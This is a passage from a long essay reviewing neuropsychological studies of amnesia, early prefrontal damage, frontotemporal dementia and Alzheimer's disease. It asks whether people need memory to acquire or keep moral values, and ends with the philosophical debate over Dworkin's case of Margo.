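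Such attachments still have value. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, argues that learning the emotional value of experiences is crucial to forming and keeping relationships. A patient who could not do this would meet even his closest carers as complete strangers.

### Why liking someone is not yet a moral value

None of these patients acquired a moral value. Johnson's patients came to like a man whose good deeds they had forgotten, but people also like dishonest people who are charming. Someone who values kindness cares about it no matter who is being kind, and whether or not they benefit from it themselves.

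The patients presumably preferred the photograph of the man who saved a life because they already cared about such things when they heard the story, and they had acquired that value before their illness. If researchers had told one group that this man was kind and another that he was rich and funny, both groups might have come to like him equally. Only the first group's liking would have had anything to do with morals, and after twenty days the patients could not have told which kind of liking they had.

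Someone who prefers good people does not necessarily behave well, either. The Korsakoff patients who told Vlot and colleagues that they would jump a queue might still have preferred the good man in the photograph.

To show that an amnesic person can acquire a moral value, researchers would have to teach the patient a value they did not already hold. They could use a game with an unfamiliar kind of wrong, in which players draw tokens from a shared pot and whoever draws a blue one takes money from another player, who is visibly upset. Amnesic patients would play many times over several weeks. A second group would play a version in which a blue token harms nobody but sets off an unpleasant noise. Before the final test, the researchers would confirm that the patients remembered neither the earlier games nor the rule about blue tokens.

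In the final test, somebody would explain the rules afresh to both groups, and a blue token would now harm a new player and make no noise. The patients could earn more by drawing blue. If those who had seen the harm gave up the extra money more often than those who had heard the noise, they would have learned more than to avoid blue tokens or unpleasant feelings. If they also objected when someone else drew a blue token, and held back in a different game with a similar harm but no tokens, that would be good evidence that the forgotten games had made them care more about this way of hurting people.

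## Childhood without lasting memories, and childhood with prefrontal damage

Everyone went through something like the game with the blue tokens in early childhood. Toddlers learn to wait their turn and not to bite, but as adults they can't remember being taught. If those forgotten lessons still affect how adults treat people, a value can form without a lasting memory of the events behind it.

Brain damage in early life allows a stricter test. Some children lose much of the hippocampus so early that they never build up a normal stock of memories of their own lives. Others remember normally but have damage to the front of the brain, and a few of them have grown up to steal and lie without remorse.

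### Infantile amnesia

Adults remember almost nothing of their first years, which psychologists call infantile amnesia. Most people's earliest memories date from the age of three or four, according to *Episodic-like memory in infancy*, an article by the psychologist Tristan Yates for the International Congress of Infant Studies. The woman who returned the bar of chocolate was seven when she did it, old enough that without her illness she could have remembered it at fifty.

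A baby's brain may never store such events, or it may store them in a form that an adult cannot retrieve. Suppose a man became trusting because his mother often comforted him when he was a baby. If his brain never stored those events, his trust formed without episodic memory. If the memories are still there, they might be supporting his trust even though he can't recall them, just as NN's blocked memories might have been supporting his habits.

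Finding out which is right is hard because babies wriggle, ignore instructions and soon lose interest. Most researchers who scanned infants' brains did so while the infants slept, which doesn't help in studying how they store what they see. Yates worked in the laboratory of Nicholas Turk-Browne, who writes in Scientific American that over more than 400 sessions his team refined its methods for keeping babies awake, still and happy.

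*Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants* (2025) describes a study in which researchers scanned the brains of 26 infants, aged four months to two years, as they looked at pictures of faces, objects and scenes they had never seen before. About a minute later, each picture reappeared beside a new one of the same kind. If an infant looked longer at the old picture, the researchers took this as a sign of memory. The hippocampus had been more active when infants first saw the pictures they later preferred, but this link was reliable only in infants over a year old.

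The researchers concluded that babies can store individual memories by about their first birthday, and that infantile amnesia may have more to do with what happens to those memories afterwards. But the babies only had to recognise single pictures after a minute, not remember who did what and where. Yates also points out that researchers have traditionally taken a preference for the familiar picture as a sign of incomplete storage. Babies also can't report whether they have the impression of reliving anything.

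Research on animals supports the idea that early memories can persist even when they can't be recalled. Young rodents also forget quickly, partly because the infant hippocampus is rapidly adding new neurons. *Long‐Term Memory Engrams From Development to Adulthood* describes experiments in which slowing this growth in infant mice made their memories last longer, while speeding it up in adult mice disrupted recall. But according to *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting*, researchers have recovered some forgotten memories by giving animals strong reminders or by artificially reactivating the hippocampal cells that hold them. In The Scientist's article *Babies Form Memories*, Turk-Browne said his group was starting to consider the "radical, almost sci-fi possibility" that human infants' memories also last into adulthood in some form.

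If he is right, infantile amnesia is weaker evidence than it first appears. An adult who can't remember being two may still have traces of particular events from that year, and those traces could affect how she behaves.

Babies can also learn from experience without remembering individual events. Yates and her colleagues had earlier found that the hippocampus helps infants as young as three months pick up regularities, well before it reliably stores individual pictures. A baby whose father nearly always picks her up when she cries could learn to expect help without remembering any particular night. Early care could affect character in this way, although a conscience requires much more than an expectation of help.

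Even a strong correlation between how parents treat their babies and the children's honesty or guilt several years later would be hard to interpret. Parents who are patient with a crying baby are usually still patient when she is five, and she can remember much of what they do then. Parents also pass on their genes. Studying children whose care changed completely at about two, for example through adoption, would be more informative. If their earlier care still predicted how they behaved at ten, later memories of the same parents could not explain it.

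Infantile amnesia also can't show whether a child needs to remember a lesson until it becomes a habit. Infants forget events faster than older children do, but not immediately. A two-year-old who is told off for biting her brother may remember it the next day and hold back for that reason. Answering the question requires evidence from children who could not remember a lesson long enough for it to become a habit.

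### Growing up with developmental amnesia

Developmental amnesia results from damage to both hippocampi early in life, most often from a lack of oxygen around birth. In *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory*, Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) described three young people with this pattern, whom they called Beth, Jon and Kate. They dated one injury to birth, another to age four or earlier, and the third to age nine. Later papers place Jon's injury around birth too.

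The parents of the three patients rated how often their children forgot each of 29 kinds of everyday things, and most ratings ranged from more than once a week to more than once a day. In one test, Vargha-Khadem and colleagues showed the patients twenty objects, each in a different place on a screen, and then asked which object belonged in which place. Healthy people learned all or nearly all of the pairs after one or two rounds on average. None of the three patients learned them in ten rounds, and their choices were barely better than guesses.

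Yet all three went to mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and general knowledge were average or a little below. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that Jon stayed at school until he was eighteen, had a verbal IQ of 108 and later worked as a gardener's assistant, though his poor memory made working difficult. Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin found the same contrast between memory for events and knowledge of facts in eleven patients, whatever their age at injury.

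The three may still have had some episodic memory, and Jon seems to remember some events from his life. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* reports that the patients' hippocampi were 43 to 61 per cent of normal volume, but that a volume loss of about 40 per cent may already mean nearly all the neurons have gone. It also questions whether the patients' learning of facts is entirely normal.

Still, they learned a great deal from events they could not recall. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, call this a conundrum, because the patients forget the events of their lives but acquire general knowledge that holds across them. A boy like Jon could presumably learn in this way that lying upsets people, even if he remembered none of his own lies, but it is less clear whether he would also come to care about upsetting them.

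The 1997 tests measured memory, intelligence and attainment at school, not morals. In *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms*, Staniloiu, Borsutzky and colleagues (2013) wrote that researchers had still paid little attention to how such patients deal with other people. They mentioned one exception, a woman known as H.C., who performed normally on several tests of understanding other minds. One of these tests whether someone can recognise when somebody has said something tactless, but a person can know that a remark will hurt and still choose to make it.

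Staniloiu and colleagues' own patient, M.L., probably has developmental amnesia. He was born seven weeks early and needed oxygen, and both his hippocampi are badly shrunken. When the researchers tested him at 27, he could recall only one event from his life, his father's attempt to kill himself by jumping out of a window. His reasoning was well above average, but he had failed at ordinary schools and finished at a special one.

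As a young schoolboy, M.L. found it hard to make contact with other children and often copied their emotions instead of expressing his own. He now gets on much better with people. When asked what the guests in a film about a dinner party felt and intended, he scored only slightly below healthy people. He rated his own empathy as average or better on two questionnaires, though his answers to a third suggested that he wanted to make a good impression. Staniloiu and colleagues mention no stealing or violence in his history.

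The person who makes decisions on M.L.'s behalf worries that he trusts people too much. He keeps lending money even though he seldom gets it back, people have repeatedly told him to stop, and he carries a reminder in his wallet. Perhaps he is just generous. He may also lend because he doesn't remember who failed to repay him, although Boswell learned to associate particular people with unpleasant feelings despite severe amnesia. Or the cause may lie outside the hippocampus. A less strict analysis of M.L.'s scans suggested tissue loss in both amygdalae, which can make people less wary of strangers. On each of these explanations, he lacks caution but not necessarily concern for others.

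The researchers also had M.L. play two games about fairness. He accepted every share another player offered him, even one euro out of a hundred. When it was his turn to divide a hundred euros, he gave away fifteen. Staniloiu and colleagues saw this as hinting at an unusual attitude to fairness. However, M.L. received the same fixed payment whatever he chose, so keeping 85 euros made no financial difference to him or anyone else. The examiner also knew who was playing, which might affect how anyone behaves.

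These reports give no reason to think that children with developmental amnesia grow up callous, though there could be smaller differences that nobody measured. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* explains that such children rely heavily on relatives and teachers and can't become as independent as others of their age. Adults who are always nearby can correct a child's behaviour on the spot, so good conduct may depend on those adults as well as on the child's own values.

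### Prefrontal damage before sixteen months

Prefrontal damage in early childhood can produce the opposite pattern. In 1999, neurologists in Iowa City described two adults, subject A and subject B, who had suffered such damage before they were sixteen months old.

A was a twenty-year-old woman. A vehicle had run her over when she was fifteen months old, and she seemed to recover within days. By the age of three, however, she hardly responded to verbal or physical punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and attacked people, and police arrested her several times for shoplifting. She had a baby at eighteen and was dangerously insensitive to its needs, and she never expressed guilt about any of her behavior.

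B was 23. Surgeons had removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. His problems appeared more slowly than A's. He had mild behaviour problems in his first years at school and little motivation by age nine. He became much worse after he left school and lost its routine. He ran up debts, stole, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them, and did nothing to support a child he had fathered. Like A, he showed no remorse.

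Neither had a bad memory. When asked to recall a list of words half an hour after learning it, A scored at the 99th percentile and B at the 68th. Their general intelligence was normal. Their parents were college-educated, had stable homes and spent a lot of time and money trying to help them, and their brothers and sisters behaved normally.

The researchers asked A and B about a man who can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug. This interview is scored on the reasons people give, not on whether they would let him steal. A and B reasoned mostly about avoiding punishment, which is typical of children of about ten. Another test resembled the case of the woman and the cashier. Participants heard about situations such as receiving too much money by mistake, and had to describe what the person would think and what would happen next. Across these tests, A and B showed little awareness of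 how decisions affect other people.

They also kept choosing the losing decks in the Iowa Gambling Task. Healthy players start to sweat slightly before they take a card from a risky deck, but A and B did not. A sudden loud noise made them sweat normally, so their bodies could react to something unpleasant, but they had apparently not learned to react in advance to a choice that had lost them money.

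### Injury in childhood and injury in adulthood

The Iowa team compared A and B with people who had suffered similar damage as adults. Both groups failed the gambling task and made poor decisions in daily life. But the team had studied more than 25 people with adult injuries, who generally did not steal or attack anyone after the initial period. They were more likely to harm themselves through bad decisions than to harm other people. They could also still explain moral and social rules in the laboratory, which A and B could not do at an adult level.

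The obvious explanation is that the adults had learned the rules before their injuries. A and B may never have learned them, because their damage disrupted the system through which punishment and reward normally teach a child. The researchers also thought that A and B felt less guilt than the adults, but they had not measured this and described it as a clinical impression.

In *Arrested development* (2014), Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues put moral scenarios to people whose vmPFC damage dated from childhood. These participants were unusually willing to approve of breaking moral rules for selfish reasons, such as avoiding an inconvenience. People injured as adults rejected such acts, as healthy people do, which agrees with the answers Koenigs and colleagues recorded. The study is better evidence than two life stories because everyone answered the same questions, but it is not entirely independent,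 since two of its authors had also worked on the 1999 report.

Age at injury may also affect when the problems appear. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that they sometimes emerge only later in life, when the brain has matured and other people expect more. B fits this description, since a doctor who examined him at six might have thought he had escaped serious harm.

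### Whether memory and morals develop separately

A and B alone could not show that moral development has its own system in the brain. Learning to treat people well might be harder than learning facts, so that almost any early brain damage would affect it first. Children with hippocampal damage could rule this out. If they remember little but develop ordinary morals, while A and B remember well but do not develop ordinary morals, difficulty can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

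The prefrontal half of the pattern rests on few people, and their injuries differed. A had damage on both sides, including the vmPFC, while B's was only on the right but extended further up and to the side. Still, their similar histories are unlikely to be a coincidence, because the damage came from a road accident in one case and a tumour in the other, and neither had a troubled family.

A more serious problem is how researchers find such patients. Neurologists in Boston had earlier described two adults with early damage to both frontal lobes, whose social and moral development had stopped at an immature stage. Both had first seen psychiatrists because of their severely abnormal behaviour. A child with a similar injury who grew up kind and reliable might never see a neurologist again. The published cases can therefore show that early prefrontal damage sometimes impairs social and moral development,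 but not how often.

For the hippocampal cases, the lack of comparable tests is a bigger problem than the number of patients. H.C. and M.L. understood other people fairly well, and M.L. seems to have been kind, but neither finding measures moral reasoning as the Iowa interview does. Researchers could give that interview to people with developmental amnesia. In *Developmental amnesia*, Vargha-Khadem, Salmond and colleagues compared six children who had been deprived of oxygen before their first birthday with five who had been deprived of it between the ages of six and fourteen. Before their injuries, the children in the older group had several years in which they could probably remember being told off or forgiven. If children need such memories to develop a conscience, people with the earlier injuries should reason less maturely and behave worse than those injured later.

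Present evidence supports the claim that remembering is not enough for moral development much more strongly than the claim that it is unnecessary. Patient A presumably remembered many of her punishments, and they barely changed her. Jon, H.C. and M.L. learned much about the world and about other people despite very poor memories of events, so they plausibly learned to care about right and wrong in the same way.

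Even a complete double dissociation would not show that morals are independent of every kind of memory. A and B failed to learn from punishment and reward, and that kind of learning also leaves a trace in the brain. It is closer to what Boswell could still do than to what he had lost. If the Iowa researchers are right, a child can become honest without remembering each lesson, as long as the lessons change what she wants to do and what she dreads. The vmPFC seems to matter most while those changes are taking place.

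## Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia: moral judgment, conduct and the capacity to value

Subjects A and B suffered frontal damage before they could learn how to treat people. Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) damages much the same part of the brain in people who learned this decades ago. It begins with changes in conduct, empathy and restraint, while memory often stays fairly good for some time. Alzheimer's disease usually starts in and around the hippocampus, and the first sign is usually forgetting recent events.

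Most of the evidence suggests that early bvFTD damages character more than early Alzheimer's disease does, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people needed their memories to keep their values. The contrast is imperfect because both diseases cause apathy, poor insight and some memory problems, as Gligorov and Langston (2021) explain in *Do You Remember Who You Are?*. The comparison is clearest in mildly affected patients, since each disease spreads as it progresses.

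### Ten dilemmas

Mendez and Shapira (2009), in *Altered emotional morality in frontotemporal dementia*, compared 21 people with frontotemporal dementia, 21 with Alzheimer's disease and 21 healthy people. All those with frontotemporal dementia had become emotionally blunted and begun to behave badly towards others. Both patient groups were only mildly impaired, scoring at least 23 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, but the Alzheimer's group had worse memories than the frontotemporal group.

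Participants first rated 24 minor wrongs from 1 (not wrong) to 4 (severely wrong). One was keeping extra change at a shop, the same temptation the woman with the ten pounds faced. The average rating was about 2.6 or 2.7 in every group, so both groups of patients still knew what other people consider wrong.

The researchers then read out ten dilemmas. Before answering, each participant had to retell the story in their own words, and the researchers reread it as often as needed. Without this check, the people with Alzheimer's disease might have been answering a question they had partly forgotten.

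The three groups gave similar answers to each of the five dilemmas that involved no direct violence. For example, nearly everyone said they would divert a runaway trolley from five workmen towards one, and nearly everyone said they would return the cash in a rich man's lost wallet. In the other five dilemmas, participants had to say whether they would personally kill someone.

| Act | Would do it: frontotemporal dementia (of 21) | Alzheimer's disease (of 21) | Healthy (of 21) |
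|---|---|---|---|
| Push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Take a healthy man's organs to save five patients | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Smother a dying man for a million dollars of insurance money | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Smother one's own baby so that soldiers do not find a hidden group | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Throw an injured person out of a sinking lifeboat | 15 | 5 | 2 |

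Across the five dilemmas, people with frontotemporal dementia chose to kill 65 per cent of the time, people with Alzheimer's disease 22 per cent and healthy people 8 per cent. A habit of saying yes cannot explain this, because in two of the stories the participant had to say no to kill. But four of the 21 people with frontotemporal dementia never chose to kill anyone.

Mendez and Shapira conclude that the people with frontotemporal dementia responded in a calculated way because they lacked the usual emotional reaction. Koenigs and colleagues had concluded something similar about people with vmPFC damage, but all of those people refused to harm anyone for selfish reasons, while 15 of the 21 people with frontotemporal dementia would smother a man for money. The man had only a week to live and the sum was huge, so perhaps they did calculate. But calculation would also favor keeping the money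 from the wallet, since its owner was very wealthy and the finder was poor, and only three of them would do so. Following explicit rules does not explain the pattern either, because the rule against killing for money is among the most explicit. A lack of feeling explains the answers about killing better than the answers about the wallet, so something else must have made these people honest about the money.

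The people with Alzheimer's disease mostly refused to kill, although their memory was worse than the healthy people's. But they chose to kill more often than the healthy people did, and the difference was statistically significant over the five dilemmas combined. They also gave a few more unusual answers to the dilemmas without violence, so they may simply have found all ten harder to think through. The researchers knew which group each person belonged to. They had also picked patients with mild disease, so the results are little guide to its later stages.

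### Other studies of judgment

In *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies, twelve including people with bvFTD and seven including people with Alzheimer's disease. One of these, *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Mendez, Anderson and Shapira), is an earlier study that shared some participants with the one described above, so those two studies are not independent. The reviewers conclude that people with Alzheimer's disease typically keep their aversion to harming others, while people with bvFTD know the norms but judge actions mainly by their results.

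Several of the studies found this concern with results. People with bvFTD judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than healthy people did, and accidental harm more harshly. Liane Young's participants with vmPFC damage also judged failed attempts more leniently. Both groups seem to give too little weight to what the person intended.

The reviewers say that people with bvFTD consistently make utilitarian choices, but the studies they list are mixed. In one, 13 patients would push the stranger off the footbridge and 9 would not. The 13 were worse at reading other people's feelings but knew as much about right and wrong. In another, 26 people with bvFTD made the same decisions as healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, but felt differently afterwards. After choosing in the hardest dilemmas, 61.5 per cent of the bvFTD group said they felt "extremely good".

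Physical measurements give some support to the idea of a missing emotional reaction. Fong, Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral and Autonomic Reactivity to Moral Dilemmas in Frontotemporal Dementia*, compared a dilemma that involved direct harm with one that did not. The direct harm made healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease more aroused and more conflicted. Ten people with bvFTD were less aroused by it, felt a smaller increase in conflict, and were more willing to do the harm.

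These patients may still care about some things. In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people with bvFTD about their reasons. The patients talked mostly about kindness, altruism and following rules, and expressed more positive emotions than negative ones. Perhaps someone with bvFTD who kills one person to save five is pleased about the five and feels little horror at the killing. This would explain both the utilitarian choices and the good mood after making them, but not smothering a man for money. People can also give kind reasons for a choice they made for no particular reason.

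Alzheimer's disease does impair moral reasoning. In a study from 2000, 25 people with the disease scored lower than 20 healthy people on a moral reasoning interview similar to the one A and B took. Low scores correlated with poor abstract and visuospatial reasoning, but not with psychiatric symptoms. A person who can no longer follow a complicated argument will struggle to explain why stealing is wrong, even if he still minds stealing.

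A French study tested moral emotions more directly. According to the Institut du Cerveau, researchers used 42 scenarios meant to arouse moral emotions and others meant to arouse similar emotions with no moral content, such as admiration for a building rather than for an altruistic act. People with frontotemporal dementia had much more trouble with the moral emotions than with the others. People with Alzheimer's disease did as well as healthy people on both.

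Most of these studies are small, and many did not properly account for how advanced each person's disease was. Capitani and colleagues also excluded studies that looked only at cheating, because they saw cheating as a matter of obeying norms and pursuing rewards. That is reasonable for a review of dilemmas, but it means that nearly all the review's evidence concerns what patients say about imaginary situations.

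### Theft, trespass and violence

Medical records show more of what people with dementia do. Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a specialist clinic in San Francisco for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "violence". They counted only behaviour that began during the illness.

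| | bvFTD (171 patients) | Alzheimer's disease (545 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any criminal behaviour | 37.4% | 7.7% |
| Criminal behaviour as a first sign of illness | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Reported to the police | 19.9% | 5.1% |
| Violence or threats of violence | 6.4% | 2.0% |

"Criminal" is a strong word for some of these acts, which ranged from speeding and urinating in public to theft and assault. The researchers included breaches of social decorum that might lead to legal trouble.

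Their examples are as informative as the rates. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease filled a trolley with groceries to give to a food bank. When she learned that the shop had nowhere to leave donations, she wheeled it out without paying, meaning to take the food to a donation centre across the street. She still wanted to feed people who needed it, but lost track of the fact that the food was not yet hers to give. A 59-year-old woman with bvFTD liked to empty bags of rubbish out of a moving car and watch each piece bounce on the road. She also visited someone else's land every day, although she apparently understood the warning that she would face prosecution if she came back.

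The types of offence fit this contrast. When people with Alzheimer's disease broke the law, they mostly committed traffic violations, and those who trespassed had wandered off. Only 4 of the 545 people with Alzheimer's disease stole anything, compared with 25 of the 171 with bvFTD. Liljegren and colleagues note that people with bvFTD can sometimes say that what they did was wrong, which may leave them without an insanity defence in American courts.

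These rates probably exaggerate the difference between the diseases. Doctors diagnose bvFTD partly by disinhibited behaviour, so a man who starts shoplifting at 55 is more likely to receive that diagnosis than a man with similar brain damage who behaves well. Doctors who suspect bvFTD are also more likely to ask about misconduct and record it. And a specialist clinic may see the most troublesome patients.

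A later Swedish study reduced the first of these problems by confirming each diagnosis after death. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, which Liljegren and others published in 2019, covered 220 people. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, a review, reports from the study that 42 per cent of people with frontotemporal dementia and 14.9 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease had behaved criminally. Among those who offended, 82 per cent of the people with frontotemporal dementia did so repeatedly, compared with 53.3 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. The difference between the diseases is therefore not just a product of how doctors diagnose them. But socially inappropriate behaviour was also common in Alzheimer's disease, occurring at some point in 56.4 per cent of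 people who had it.

*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies covering 236,360 people. The average rate of criminal behaviour was 53 per cent in bvFTD and 12 per cent in Alzheimer's disease. In studies that included both groups, the odds of criminal behaviour were 5.2 times as high in frontotemporal dementia as in Alzheimer's disease. The size of this difference varied between studies much more than chance would explain, partly because some used police registers and others used medical notes. Without the two studies that deviated most, the ratio rose to 6.4 and the excess variation disappeared. The direction of the difference is well established, but the exact rates depend heavily on how criminal behaviour is counted.

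Police registers avoid some of the bias of a specialist clinic. Schroeter and colleagues describe Finnish research that linked medical and police records for about 90,000 people with dementia. In the four years before diagnosis, people with frontotemporal dementia and people with Alzheimer's disease both offended more often than the general population. After diagnosis, offending fell by up to half, to about the general population's level or below.

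Diagnosis is unlikely to have restored anyone's character. Families may have taken away the car keys or started going along on shopping trips, and many patients would have become too disabled to offend. Police may also have stopped recording minor offences once they knew the person was ill. For the same reasons, a clean record late in the disease is poor evidence of good values. The excess of offences before an Alzheimer's diagnosis is just as hard to interpret, because a register does not show whether a man ignored a red light or did not take it in.

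### How Alzheimer's disease changes people

Families of people with Alzheimer's disease do report changes in personality. Gligorov and Langston describe apathy, greater emotional instability, and declining conscientiousness and insight throughout the disease. In *Personality changes in Alzheimer's disease* (2011), Robins Wahlin and Byrne reviewed studies of these changes and found that conscientiousness fell the most, by two to three standard deviations. A drop that large would take someone of average conscientiousness into the lowest few per cent of the population. Agreeableness, which includes kindness and cooperation, also fell.

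The fall in conscientiousness partly reflects memory loss. Questionnaires measure conscientiousness by whether someone is organised, finishes tasks and does what he has promised, so a man who forgets his promises will score badly however much he cares about them. Molaison had the same difficulty. A fall in agreeableness is more worrying because kindness in the moment requires less memory. However, relatives usually rated the patient's earlier personality when they were already living with the effects of the illness, and may have remembered a kinder person than the one they had known.

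Some of the changes worsen as the disease advances. In *The spectrum of behavioral changes in Alzheimer's disease* (1996), Mega and colleagues asked carers about 50 patients, and the carers reported apathy in 72 per cent, agitation in 60 per cent and disinhibition in 36 per cent. Apathy and agitation were worse in patients with greater cognitive impairment.

Apathy can look like indifference to other people. A woman who used to telephone her sister every Sunday may stop because she no longer starts anything by herself, yet still be delighted when her sister calls. Agitation is often a response to confusion. Even someone with excellent values might hit the carer helping her into the bath if she believed a stranger was undressing her. Apathy and confusion won't explain every case, though. As Alzheimer's disease spreads into the frontal lobes, it probably damages some of what bvFTD damages first,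 and then a change in conduct may well be a change in character.

The finding that people with Alzheimer's disease keep their aversion to harm therefore applies mainly to the milder stages, when people can still answer questions about dilemmas. There is much less evidence about severe dementia, the stage philosophers have discussed most.

### Margo

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mystery novels, but her place in the book seemed to change at random from day to day. She painted the same simple shapes and listened to the same music over and over, and she enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever met.

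The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used Margo's case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He supposed that, while still well, she had signed a document asking not to be treated for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She then gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Her doctors have to decide whether to follow the document or treat a woman who plainly enjoys her life.

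Dworkin thought that following the document would respect her autonomy. His argument depends on distinguishing experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, such as a pleasant meal, which matter only because of how they feel. Critical interests concern what makes a life good, such as being close to one's children or doing worthwhile work. Someone whose children secretly despise him has a worse life even if he never finds out.

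Dworkin held that people judge their critical interests by looking at their lives as a whole, somewhat as a reader judges a novel. The ending matters because it can fit the rest or spoil it. A scholar who prized her independence might reasonably think that ten years of contented dependence would be a bad ending for her. Margo can no longer form such an opinion because she has lost the sense of a life stretching from her past into her future. The only interests she can still form are experiential. Her critical interests remain those she had when she was well, so only the earlier Margo could say what they require. Dworkin accepted that there might be good reasons to treat her pneumonia, but insisted that treatment would violate her autonomy.

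In her reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people see their lives as stories with a theme to protect. Many take things as they come, and would not think that a few happy, confused years had ruined the preceding seventy. People who sign advance directives may also know little about dementia and imagine it as constant misery. Other people can change their minds when a situation they dreaded turns out to be bearable, but on Dworkin's view Margo can't, because her present contentment does not count as a change of mind.

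Dresser also asked why the earlier woman should have authority over the present one. If Margo has lost nearly all psychological connection with the person who signed the document, the two may not be the same person in the sense that matters, and nobody may refuse antibiotics on a stranger's behalf. Dworkin could answer that she is plainly the same human being and that her family regards her as such, though relatives do not always feel that a patient is still the same person. Dresser's stronger point, which holds even if they are the same person, is that untreated pneumonia would hurt only the present Margo, who would lose a life she enjoys for the sake of a concern she no longer has.

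Dworkin and Dresser both assume that Margo's present concerns are a matter of enjoyment. Dworkin thinks that enjoyment should give way to her earlier convictions, and Dresser disagrees. Neither relies on the possibility that someone with Alzheimer's disease still has convictions.

### Valuing and desiring

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that many people with Alzheimer's still have critical interests. She agreed with Dworkin that these interests deserve special respect, but disagreed that people must be able to consider their lives as a whole to have them. On her account, anyone who still values things has critical interests, and valuing requires much less than Dworkin believed.

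She separated valuing from desiring in two ways. Someone who values a thing, rather than merely desiring it, believes that it is worth caring about and that it would be a mistake or a loss to stop. For example, a man might happily take a pill that removed his taste for crisps, but he would be horrified at the suggestion of one that removed his loving concern for his daughter, even if the pill also guaranteed that he would never miss that concern.

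The other mark of valuing is that it is tied to a person's sense of their own worth. The man will feel ashamed if he lets his daughter down and proud if he has been a good father, but he will not think less of himself because he had no crisps today. Even a very strong desire can have no bearing on self-respect, so strength is not what distinguishes valuing from desiring.

A person can show both marks without remembering his life story or when he came to care about something. He has to be convinced now that it matters and able to feel that he has lived up to it or fallen short. The woman who gives back the extra ten pounds values honesty in this sense if she would be ashamed to keep the money and would not want to become someone who felt no shame.

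One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B., a retired academic with fairly advanced Alzheimer's disease, whom the psychologist Steven Sabat had studied at a day centre. Dr B. avoided the centre's games and group activities, which he called "filler", but he was keen to help with Sabat's research, which he thought of as a serious scientific project. He seems to have ranked these activities by how worthwhile they were rather than how much fun, and to have taken pride in being of use to science.

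Sabat was also attentive and treated Dr B. as a colleague, so Dr B. may have just enjoyed his company, which would make his enthusiasm a desire. But that does not explain why Dr B. looked down on the games, and the word "filler" is a criticism of how they used his time. Dr B.'s case is better evidence than Molaison's remarks about helping other people, because Dr B. turned down one thing in favour of another rather than just answering a question about how he felt.

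Like people with hippocampal damage, a person with Alzheimer's disease may still hold a value but fail to apply it. Jaworska thought that carers should then do the planning for the patient, guided by what he still values. The woman with the trolley of groceries had a good aim and needed this kind of help, which somebody could have given by taking her to the till.

Her account suggests that either memory or the capacity to value can be lost without the other. The people with bvFTD who felt extremely good after deciding to sacrifice someone could presumably remember their lives quite well. If they would not be ashamed of anything they did to another person, they have lost one of her two marks of valuing other people's welfare. They may still have the other, since the patients whom Antoniou and colleagues interviewed appealed to kindness as if it mattered. Some people with bvFTD may therefore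 be somewhere between valuing a thing and merely approving of it.

Jaworska's view has less clear implications for Margo. Firlik's description shows that she enjoyed painting, but not whether she thought it worth doing or was ever proud or ashamed of a picture. If she thought it worth doing or felt such pride or shame, she still had values, and a doctor who withheld antibiotics would be overriding them in favour of older ones. If she only enjoyed it, Jaworska's reply to Dworkin does not support treating her, and the case for treatment has to rest on Dresser's arguments. A carer could get some evidence of which was true by watching how Margo reacted when she spoiled a picture or when someone praised a good one.

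### Asking the same people twice

A few studies have tested whether people with dementia give consistent answers when asked what matters to them. In *Are Persons with Cognitive Impairment Able to State Consistent Choices?* (2001), Feinberg and Whitlatch interviewed 51 people twice and found that they answered questions about their preferences and daily care consistently. Their scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination ranged from 13 to 26 out of 30, so some were considerably more impaired than the patients who judged the ten dilemmas.

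In *Three Methods of Assessing Values for Advance Care Planning*, Karel, Moye and colleagues (2007) asked people over sixty, with and without dementia, about their values concerning quality of life and medical care. Nine months later they repeated the questions that offered a choice between two answers. People with dementia were generally as consistent as those without it.

Poor memory makes this consistency more impressive in one respect. A healthy person might repeat her earlier answer to seem consistent. Someone who has forgotten the first interview cannot, so a matching answer must come from something that lasted between the interviews.

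As with K.R., the people in these studies may only have retained out-of-date information about themselves. A woman who says twice that she values her independence might be reporting a fact she learned about herself long ago, even though she is now happiest when other people decide for her. Many of the questions also concerned preferences about care, and a steady preference for baths over showers is not a conviction about what matters in life. To apply Jaworska's distinction, an interviewer would have to ask the woman whether she would mind if she stopped caring about her independence, and whether she is ever ashamed of needing help.

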